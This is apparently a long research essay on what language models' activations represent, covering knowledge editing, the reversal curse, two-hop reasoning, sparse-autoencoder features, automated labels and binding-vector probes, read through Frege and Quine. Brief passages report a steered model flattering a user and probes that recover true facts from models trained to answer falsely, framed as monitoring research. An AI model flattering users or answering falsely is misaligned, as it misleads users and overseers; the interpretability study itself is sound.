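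If the model kept its old belief under the other description, as Lois does with Clark Kent, it should give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures, drawn from all the tests, for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of these failures. In the rest, they declined to answer, named the wrong thing or produced unrelated text.

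Researchers still use these tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the Prince example to explain its evaluation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made 100 edits to each of several newer models, including ones from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and diffusion models, which fill in missing words instead of writing strictly from left to right. The diffusion models did as well as the others or better, but the comparison is rough because each score covers only the edits that took hold, between 18 and 99 of them. When tested on facts about the subject that should have stayed the same, the diffusion models were right only 51 to 73 per cent of the time and the others 41 to 65 per cent.

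### From A to B and not back

These failures might be due to editing the model's weights directly. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided such edits by training models on new sentences in the usual way. They invented people and gave each a description that fitted nobody else. Some training sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact used in the test appeared in 30 different wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

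When the training text put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 then produced the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the text put the name first, the model produced the description from the name 50 per cent of the time. On questions that reversed the training order, it scored 0.1 per cent or less. When asked about the director of "A Journey Through Time", it gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher probability than another random name from the training data.

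Berglund and colleagues point out that identity is symmetric, so if A is B, then B is A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, Socrates is human, but it makes no sense to say that human is Socrates. The reversal is valid here because each invented description fits only one person.

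The researchers found a similar pattern in facts that GPT-4 had already learned. It could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across 1,000 celebrities, it identified parents 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the children of those parents, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. GPT-4's training may have discouraged it from discussing private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, so the experiment on invented people is better evidence.

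*DiffER* (2026) explains the asymmetry with the same lookup mechanism that ROME exploits, in which a key retrieves its value but not the reverse. The asymmetry could still come from training models to predict text from left to right, and work in 2026 shows that other training can reduce it.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in the training sentences and trained models to restore them. The models saw facts about invented celebrities in only one order, and were then asked about them in reverse. Gemma 3 4B answered 45 per cent of these questions correctly, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, answered 86.4 per cent. When the researchers never hid the first term of a sentence, both scores fell to zero. The models apparently need practice at predicting the first term from the second, which is close to being taught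 the reverse fact.

Similarly, for a single fact, the activations that led from A to B were far from those that led from B to A. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the step between these two from the step between unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two entries for what we would call one fact, though they allow that a non-linear link might connect them.

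In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A model with a billion parameters then answered up to half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before. The added sentences contain no new facts, which suggests that the model's earlier failures were not due to missing information. For a one-layer network, they prove that training only on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. Adding the identity sentences leads training to a solution in which Alice scores highest. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite directions.

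Frege's puzzle began from the observation that "a is a" is uninformative, while "a is b" can be informative. Here the uninformative sentence helps the model, though it could not help a person who lacked only information. Ma and colleagues also mention a second type of added sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which is less trivial because it shows the model how to use "wife".

### Joining two facts

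In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested something much closer to substitution than reversing a sentence is. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" refer to the same person, so the model only has to replace the first with the second.

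The training data included 450 such pairs as examples, each with the combined question and its answer. For the other 243 pairs, the models could state both facts and usually combined them when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

A possible explanation is that the facts were stored in the wrong order. A network runs through its layers once for each word it produces, so it must retrieve Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced the first kind of fact into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that order was not the only problem.

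The models did succeed when both facts came from the same training document, and often when one of the facts was familiar. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. So models can substitute one description for another without writing out the steps, but whether they do depends on how they learned the facts.

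Newer models do better with facts that all the models learned in the ordinary way. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the model has to treat "the age at which Tesla died" as another term for 86 and answer "radon". GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of such questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. Gemini got that score when the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which seems to give the model more room to compute. Without the count, it scored 46 per cent. Gemini's developers do not let users switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

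Scale may not be the only way to improve two-step answers. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small networks on artificial facts. A standard network answered almost no two-step questions when the intermediate item, like Hay, had not appeared in any two-step training example. They also built networks that run through their layers twice and pass the intermediate item to the second round as a word. Two of the three versions answered almost every question, as long as the training rewarded only the final answer. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, they improved at first and then got worse.

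*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a network can retrieve the intermediate item correctly and still fail to use it in later layers. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it may represent John Lennon internally but fail to retrieve Yoko Ono. This is the most awkward finding for interpretability, because a researcher who found Lennon in the activations would be right about whom the description picked out, but could not infer that the network would treat "the performer of 'Imagine'" and "John Lennon" alike.

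### Failed inferences and opaque reports

Opacity is a property of belief reports, whereas the experiments found failures of inference in the systems those reports describe. Either can occur without the other. Lois makes no error in reasoning, yet on the notional reading it is false that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Salmon could accept every result so far and still hold that names in a belief report are interchangeable. If an edited model gave different answers for "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson", he would say that it had failed to recognise the same proposition in two guises.

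A failed inference shows that opacity matters in practice when the model gives settled but different answers about one thing under two terms. The Darrieux edit is such a case, if the few trials are typical. On the notional reading, the report that the model believes Darrieux's mother tongue is English would be true, but the same report would be false if it identified her by her film instead of her name. A developer who tested only her name and announced that the belief had changed would mislead anyone who then used the model to discuss her films.

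Most failures in the ripple-effect tests are less clear. When a model answers with nonsense, we have a reason not to attribute the new belief to it under the other description, but we have no contrary belief to attribute instead.

The reversal curse has less to do with opacity than its slogan suggests. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" contain the same two terms, with the same Fregean senses. No term has been substituted, and a difference in sense cannot explain why a model would accept one sentence and not the other. GPT-4 might well have accepted both if asked, since a yes-or-no question supplies both terms. It had trouble producing one term when given the other, which is better described as failed recall.

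The experiment on Russ and Hay comes closest to Quine's argument. Balesni's models had the information that a is b and that b is F, but still could not answer questions about a. So tests showing that a model believes both things do not establish that it believes that a is F, because ignorance of the identity is not the only thing that could make that report false. Even when a model knows that two terms refer to the same thing, we need to test a report with the term used in the report.

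### When the facts are in the prompt

One could reply that the models can make these inferences but have trouble retrieving facts stored in their weights. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 easily reverses "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. GPT-3 then passed all the tests that used other names and 66 to 91 per cent of those that used other descriptions, depending on the set of facts. It still did poorly on logical consequences in two of the three sets, partly because it often declined to answer.

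Written reasoning helps in much the same way, because each step puts a fact into the text that the model reads next. Balesni's models only had to write that Russ's spouse is Hay. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) proposes adding worked reasoning to the prompt to handle the ripple effects that editing misses.

The reply is convincing for large models with short, clean prompts, but less so elsewhere. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess when the prompt also contains irrelevant premises. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of these facts. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and word fragments, scored at best about 50 per cent, against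 33 for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when about 500 words of unrelated text came first. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two- and three-step questions when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them.

Even where the reply succeeds, which belief reports are true changes as the model writes. Before writing anything, one of Balesni's models can give Hay's birthplace but not that of Russ's spouse. After writing "Russ's spouse is Hay", it can give both. A researcher who reads its activations before that sentence and one who reads its final answer could therefore disagree about whether it believes that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, and both could be right.

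## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the words used to label it

Researchers have to divide a model's activations into parts small enough to label before they can say what the activations represent. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. The best-known feature found this way is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", but the bridge has other names and fits many descriptions.

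### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a language model with a single layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained autoencoders to reproduce activations from its middle layer. The largest had 34 million features, each with its own fixed direction *d* in activation space. It processes an activation *x* in two steps:

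1. For each feature, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with 0. This gives the feature's strength, *f*.
2. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a fixed vector *b*. This gives the reconstruction *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training minimises the average of this loss:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

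The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so training leaves most of them at 0. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation among activations.

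The autoencoder's training loss doesn't include any words, and Šekrst and Geld point out that it would be just as low if nobody could interpret the features. To label a feature, someone has to examine the texts on which it is most active and find what they have in common. With Othello-GPT, researchers chose the predicates "black" and "white" before training their probes. Templeton and colleagues note that an autoencoder would not have required choosing those predicates in advance, but researchers still have to choose words when they label its features.

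### What activates the feature

Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fit about 1,000 examples, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). It rated the examples with strong activity as highly consistent with the label. The feature also responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

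The feature also responds to text about the bridge in languages other than English. When the researchers gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

Anthropic's researchers tested the feature's effect on behaviour by fixing its strength at ten times the highest value they had observed. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public use a version with the feature amplified. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking this version to name a pet pelican. It suggested "Golden Gate" and praised the bird's orange colour and suspension cables.

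*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on behaviour. That is a good reason to base the label on those activations, but a monitoring system that treated any activity in the feature as a thought about the bridge would usually be wrong.

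### Four labels for one feature

"The bridge" is only one possible label for the feature. The feature might instead respond to the bridge's name, to whatever is San Francisco's best-known landmark, or to talk about the bridge. The table gives the activity we would expect if each label were correct.

| Input | The bridge | Its name | The city's best-known landmark | Talk about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
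| A photograph of the bridge, without text | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A report about a ship named *Golden Gate Bridge* | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A description of the city's best-known landmark in 1900, before the bridge existed | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The pictures are good evidence against "its name", but the Wikipedia sentences are weaker evidence because each contains the bridge's name in the language of the article. Claude also has separate features for words. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the four most active features after the bridge feature were those for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks.

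The feature's response to pictures also counts against the label "talk about the bridge", but not against "talk about or pictures of the bridge". No input could show whether this wider label or "the bridge" is right, since Claude encounters the bridge only in texts and pictures. Chalmers's two families of theory support different labels. A theory based on correlation supports the wider label, because the bridge is there whether or not the feature is active, and the activity correlates with the bridge being mentioned or shown. A theory based on use supports "the bridge", because when researchers amplified the feature, Claude claimed to be a bridge rather than a conversation about one.

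The label "San Francisco's best-known landmark" can be read in two ways. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* uses a similar one, describing the feature as responding to a mention or picture of "this most famous San Francisco landmark". If the label only identifies what the feature is about, it is as accurate as "the Golden Gate Bridge", and no experiment could favour either. If it means that the feature represents something *as* the city's most famous landmark, an experiment could refute it. A researcher could test whether the feature responds to the label in a text from 1900, before the bridge was built, or in a story where an earthquake destroys the bridge and a skyscraper becomes the city's most famous landmark.

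Two names for the bridge are harder to separate, because they refer to the same bridge in any story. This feature is active for both the English and the Chinese name, so its activity gives no reason to prefer either as its label. But the features for particular words and phrases may differ between the two names. The whole activation can therefore differ even though this feature is active for both, and the model's answers may depend on the difference, as Pythia-12B's did with "David Guetta" and "Jack Back".

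The autoencoder can also affect whether a list of active features contains a name or a description. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A model can still represent a place that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues suggest that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A larger autoencoder might have a single feature for the city. A researcher using the smaller autoencoder would then report a description, and one using the larger would report a name, although both had examined the same activation.

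The feature's weak activity on other bridges raises the disjunction problem again, because it could be a mistaken response to those bridges or a correct response to a wider class. Templeton and colleagues mention several explanations, including that the strength of the activity reflects the model's confidence, that related ideas activate the feature weakly, and that the autoencoder separates features imperfectly. One test could use a photograph of the similar red suspension bridge in Lisbon, with and without a caption naming the city. If the caption made the activity disappear, the activity was probably part of a guess about which bridge was shown. If the activity stayed the same, similarity would be a better explanation.

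### From concepts to propositions

Templeton and colleagues also found a feature they labelled "sycophantic praise". Chalmers uses it to question whether every feature represents a concept. People can flatter their superiors without thinking of it as sycophancy, or even having that concept. He therefore suggests that the feature may mark how the model is behaving rather than something it represents.

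The distinction is important, but the evidence does not fit his description well. He says the feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, but in the published examples the model is reading flattery, such as a toast to the Emperor Nero, rather than flattering anyone. The feature does affect Claude's behaviour. With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an "unmatched genius".

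These results fit a feature that responds to flattering language, which it could do without representing the concept of sycophancy. To test for the concept, a researcher could check whether the feature activates on a dictionary definition of "sycophant", which describes flattery without flattering anyone. To test whether the feature marks the model's own behaviour, the researcher would have to measure it while an unaltered model flatters a user.

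Even a correct label for a concept is not enough to identify what the model believes, because "Golden Gate Bridge" is neither true nor false. We would expect the feature to be active on "The Golden Gate Bridge is orange", on the denial of that sentence, and on a question about the bridge's colour. Chalmers suggests that an autoencoder could produce a log of active concepts, but such a log would not show which proposition the concepts form or what attitude the model has towards it, as in his example of *kill* and *humans*.

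Some features come closer to propositions. One was active on a misspelt variable in three programming languages and on other errors, such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues amplified it, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it well below zero, Claude responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. "There is an error in this code" therefore describes the feature better than "error" does. But Chalmers thinks there cannot be a separate feature for every proposition, because there are far too many propositions.

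### Labels written by language models

People cannot label millions of features by hand. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated the work for neurons in GPT-2, and others have since applied similar methods to autoencoders. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a label. A model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and the label is scored by how well the predictions match the measured activity. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both steps and found that labels for 100 random features scored much better than labels for 100 random neurons.

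Šekrst and Geld report that, as the OpenAI researchers had acknowledged, a label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to, and may then fail on different data. This is the problem of co-extensive predicates that arose with "black" and "mine".

Scores for co-referring labels are also hard to interpret because they depend on what the predicting model has learned. If it has learned that the Golden Gate Bridge is San Francisco's best-known landmark, it will probably make similar predictions from either label, so the scores will be similar. If it has not learned this, the scores may differ, but only because of that gap in the predicting model's training. For example, a feature might respond to David Guetta under both his names, but the label "Jack Back" could get a low score because the predicting model has never connected that name with Guetta.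 The low score would not show that the model under study treats the names differently.

### Tools that describe activations in sentences

Newer tools describe a whole activation in sentences. In one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model describes an activation and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Šekrst and Geld explain why the descriptions are in readable English. The describing copy first learns to imitate Claude's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the style it has learned.

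The score for the reconstructions is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction gets a score of 1, and guessing the mean gets 0. Co-referring names could well get different scores, as the two descriptions of Texas could. Suppose guessing the mean gives an error of 100, descriptions containing "Clark Kent" give an error of 30, and the same descriptions with "Superman" give 34. The scores for the two names would then be 0.70 and 0.66.

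Such a difference would be hard to interpret. If the original text used the name "Clark Kent", the activation may preserve traces of that name regardless of how the model represents the man. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a finding by Anurin that publicly released autoencoders of this kind largely summarise their input and often invent quotations from it. The choice of name could also come from Claude's summaries. If the summaries always replaced "the big orange bridge in San Francisco" with "the Golden Gate Bridge", the describing copy would learn to do the same.

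*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that false claims about the input stayed about as frequent as training went on. But even perfect accuracy would not show which of several co-referring terms matches how the model thinks of the bridge. "The text mentions San Francisco's best-known landmark" is true of a text about the bridge, whether or not the model thinks of the bridge in that way.

An intervention would be more informative. When a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and, using the same method as with the odd and even numbers, got the model to write "mouse" about half the time. A researcher could change "Superman" to "Clark Kent" in the same way and ask the model whether the man can fly. If the answer changed from yes to no, and unrelated edits of similar size had no such effect, the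 choice of name would affect the model's behaviour.

*Activation Oracles* trains models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The training uses yes-or-no questions, prediction of the words before or after an activation, and questions about the instructions the other model received. Researchers can score the answers because they know the original text. But an oracle could detect the Golden Gate Bridge in an activation, infer on its own that the bridge is San Francisco's best-known landmark, and correctly answer "yes" to a question about that landmark. A high score would not show which model had linked the bridge to that description.

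An oracle's "no" is also ambiguous. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can express in the intended answer. An oracle might detect the bridge under its usual name but miss it under an unusual description, even if the activation contained enough information for both.

### Do language models register opacity?

A language model that writes labels may also have to report what someone believes, for instance when an activation concerns a character in a story. If it ignores opacity, it could turn "Lois believes that Superman can fly" into the false report "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly." In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, two models from before 2020, for this kind of error.

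They paired names with descriptions, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only pairs that the model under test could match when prompted. They then put each term in turn into the same sentence. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, since she might be a neighbour of Gagarin's who doesn't know he has been to space.

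A probe trained on the models' representations of such sentences classified every pair correctly, but it could do so just by detecting verbs such as "wants", without any information about which term had changed. Wu and colleagues therefore joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", so that the right answer depended on whether the changed term came after "speaks" or "wants". Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, close to chance. With GPT-2-XL, the probe classified most pairs as equivalent, getting 85.3 per cent of the equivalent pairs right but only 15.5 per cent of the others.

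A test that measured how similar the two representations were, without using a probe, also found no clear sign of opacity. The researchers had excluded pairs the models could not match, so ignorance of who Gagarin was cannot explain these results. But a probe on a summary of the whole sentence might miss information that a model would use when answering a question. Wu and colleagues also found that further training on meaning could teach models the distinction. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the models that write labels today are far more capable.

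Early tests of chatbots gave similar results on a much smaller scale. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023), a model agreed to replace "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid" in a report of John's thoughts, which changed the reported thought to "Madrid was not always Madrid". *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) reports a similar mistake with Billy the Kid and his other name. Both papers conclude that neural networks cannot handle opacity in principle. A few examples cannot establish this claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the many cases in which models answer differently when only the name changes.

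*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested belief reports more broadly, using stories in which a character has a false belief about where something is. The odds of a correct answer were about three times as high when the question said that John *thinks* the wine is in a certain place as when it said that he *goes* there to get it. One suggested explanation is that models have learned to associate "thinks" with a contrast with reality. That would be a shortcut much like the one Wu and colleagues tried to rule out.

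Science Media Centre Spain describes a 2025 study in which researchers put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The most recent models were over 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but they had trouble with false statements that began "I believe that". The researchers varied whether a belief was true, but not the words used to refer to what the belief was about.

Two benchmarks come closer to testing substitution. *CogToM* (2026) includes stories in which a character may mistake one thing for another because they look alike. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a task in which models decide whether "Isabella recognizes that a group of people walks in the square" follows from a more detailed report about a crowd. But "crowd" and "group of people" are close in meaning, so a model could do well by comparing meanings, without considering whether Isabella knows that both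 descriptions fit the same thing.

A more direct test would be to give current models stories like Ralph's and ask which belief reports follow. In some versions, Ralph should learn that the man in the brown hat is the man at the beach. A model that rejected every substitution after "believes" would do well on the original story but fail on those versions.

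## Greg in Italy and the red circle: decoding who a proposition is about

Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru. A list of active features might include both names and both countries, but the list would be the same if Greg lived in Peru and Laura in Italy. To answer questions about the text, a model must keep track of which country goes with which person. Researchers have found vectors that encode these pairings. These vectors are the strongest evidence so far that a network's states can be tied to a particular thing and not merely to a word.

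### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the language model LLaMA 30b texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the activation at each name or country is the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one that marks which pair it belongs to:

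- "Alice": *f*(Alice) + *b*₁
- "France": *g*(France) + *c*₁
- "Bob": *f*(Bob) + *b*₂
- "Thailand": *g*(Thailand) + *c*₂

On this account, the model identifies Bob's country as the one whose marker, *c*₂, matches Bob's marker, *b*₂. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure the markers themselves, but they could estimate the difference *b*₂ − *b*₁. They subtracted the activation at the first name from the activation at the second and averaged the result over 500 texts with different names, so that the parts due to particular names cancelled out.

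Adding this difference at "Alice" and subtracting it at "Bob" should swap their markers, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The model did so, and its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 1 per cent. Swapping the countries' markers instead had almost the same effect, and swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

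The intervention changes whom the model's answers are about while the words stay the same, so this is better evidence than the clustering of a thing's names, which could reflect similar contexts. The markers also do not depend on the subject matter. In texts about three people and their capitals, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones estimated from texts about favourite foods, and the model still answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. But the mechanism is not universal. In a multiple-choice task, a related model stored each answer's letter and text together instead of giving them matching markers.

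The model would attach Alice's marker to any other name in her place. The marker means something like "the first person in this text". Feng and Steinhardt say the model "believes" whatever text would fit its answers, but only as shorthand.

### From "Greg" and "Italy" to a proposition

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these markers to translate activations into a list of propositions. This required a measure of how well two markers match. They first moved the two names' markers to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they pushed the activation at a name in direction *x* and the activation at a country in direction *y*, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose above one half. Pairs of directions that raised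 it count as matching. They found these pairs from the second derivatives of that probability, and 50 of the activation's 5,120 dimensions were enough to exchange markers successfully.

The complete method has four steps:

1. A name probe examines the activation at each position in the text and outputs one of 60 first names or nothing.
2. Three more probes do the same for 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.
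3. Each country, occupation or food goes with the name whose activation matches it best.
4. Each pair becomes a proposition, so that "Greg" and "Italy" yield "Greg lives in Italy".

The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences about two people. They tested them on similar sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table compares how often the probes got all six propositions about a text right with how often the model did when asked about each fact.

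| Text | Probes (%) | Asking the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97 | 100 |
| Short stories | 55 | 93 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26 | 40 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 98 | 7 |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 55 | 4 |

A single mistake makes a whole text count as wrong. Feng and colleagues also divided the number of propositions in both the probes' list and the correct list by the number in either. One wrong proposition out of six gives 5/7, or 0.71. The average for the short stories was 0.90, so the probes got most of the individual propositions right.

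The results with the misleading instruction show that the activations still contain the facts when the answers are wrong. That is useful for monitoring, though not very surprising, since a model needs the right answer to give the opposite. In a harder case, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored 0 on the measure of overlap, while the probes scored 0.68.

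The output is only loosely a proposition, because the probes never decode the verb. The method supplies "lives in" whenever the probes find a country, so it would presumably turn "Greg hates Italy" into "Greg lives in Italy". It also has no way to detect "not", so it doesn't solve Chalmers's problem of distinguishing "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented.

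The facts in these texts also never change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used descriptions of seven boxes whose contents change. Probes on the last activation of Llama 3.1 70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes, so a model may not keep an up-to-date summary in one place for a probe to read.

### The name or the person?

The output "Greg lives in Italy" has a name as its subject because the probe can output only names from its list. But the pairing with Italy depends on the marker, which is separate from the name. Two of the experiments help show what the marker stands for.

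In the first, Feng and Steinhardt used texts in which two people share a name, such as a Carol from Italy who likes the arts and a Carol from Japan who likes hunting. The model always answered correctly when asked what each Carol likes. When the researchers swapped the markers on the two countries, it gave the other Carol's hobby. The model therefore cannot be organising the facts by name alone, and a probe that reported "Carol likes arts" and "Carol likes hunting" would lose a distinction that the model makes. But because the researchers changed the markers on the countries and hobbies, the result does not show that the two occurrences of "Carol" had different markers. The model could have linked Italy directly to the arts.

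The second experiment comes closer to testing substitution. Feng and colleagues examined two illustrative texts that mention Greg and Laura by name and then refer to them as "the former" and "the latter". The activations at "the former" matched those at "Greg", even when "the latter" came first. In a test with 512 texts, the probes did well when "the former" came first. When "the latter" came first, they assigned both countries correctly in only 44 per cent of texts, compared with an expected 25 per cent for random pairing and 0 per cent for pairing by order alone. The measured match therefore depends partly on whom the text is about and partly on word order.

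"The former" is also an easy case, since anyone who understands the phrase can tell whom it refers to. Lois's difficulty arises when one person has two proper names, and no one seems to have tried the probes on a text like that. Suppose a text says that Greg publishes novels under the name Scott, that Greg lives in Italy and Laura in Peru, and that Scott likes cheese. A researcher could measure how well the activation at "Scott" matches the one at "Italy". Two names that occur close together might have similar markers anyway, so a second set of texts should say that Scott is Greg's brother. A third should leave out the statement about the pseudonym, so that nothing in the text indicates that Greg is Scott.

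If "Scott" has Greg's marker in the first set of texts only, the marker stands for the person described, and the probe's output could just as well have been that Scott lives in Italy. If "Scott" has its own marker, the model might still answer "Italy" when asked where Scott lives, by first working out that Scott is Greg. To test whether it does this, the researcher could swap the markers on "Greg" and "Laura" and leave every other activation unchanged. The answer should change to "Peru" if the model reaches the country through Greg, and remain "Italy" if it goes straight from Scott's marker to the country.

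The answer may be mixed. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that markers based on position work well at the beginning and end of a text but become unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on other mechanisms, including a lexical one, which looks up a fact by the word it goes with. Such a mechanism could find Greg's country from "Greg" but not from "Scott", even if the model had the information that the two are the same man.

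### Which object is on the left?

Greg exists only in a text, but a picture can contain an object for the model's state to be about, and a researcher can move that object without changing the question. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) did this in *Who Is Left of Whom?* with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Most of their pictures show two or three coloured shapes, such as a red circle to the left of a blue square. They ask the model whether the circle is to the left or right of the square. The circle is the target, the object to be located, and the square is the reference object.

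The researchers changed each case in two ways:

- They swapped the objects in the picture and kept the question.
- They kept the picture and swapped the roles, asking whether the blue square is to the left or right of the red circle.

Swapping either the roles or the objects reverses the right answer. A model can do well on single questions and still fail to answer both questions in a pair correctly. One version of LLaVA 1.6 answered 89 per cent of questions about photographs correctly, but it got both questions right in 81 per cent of pairs with swapped roles and 78 per cent of pairs with swapped objects. Some language models that received written descriptions of the shapes nearly always answered "left" or "above", which gave them a score of 50 per cent, and they never got both questions in a pair right.

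To find out how three of the models represent position, Song and colleagues recorded the activation at the words "red circle" in the question. They subtracted the average activation for all red circles, which removes what is specific to that kind of object, and then averaged what remained over all objects on the left. This gave a position vector for "left", and they calculated the others in the same way. In pictures with three objects in a row, the vectors for left, middle and right were in the corresponding order. The activation at the words "red circle" therefore contained information about where the object was, although the question did not mention its position.

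The researchers next swapped the position vectors at the two objects' names, leaving the picture and the question unchanged. The table shows how often the model's preferred answer changed to match the swap, at the layer where the effect was strongest.

| Input | LLaVA 1.6 (%) | InternVL 3.5 (%) | Pixtral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Written description | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
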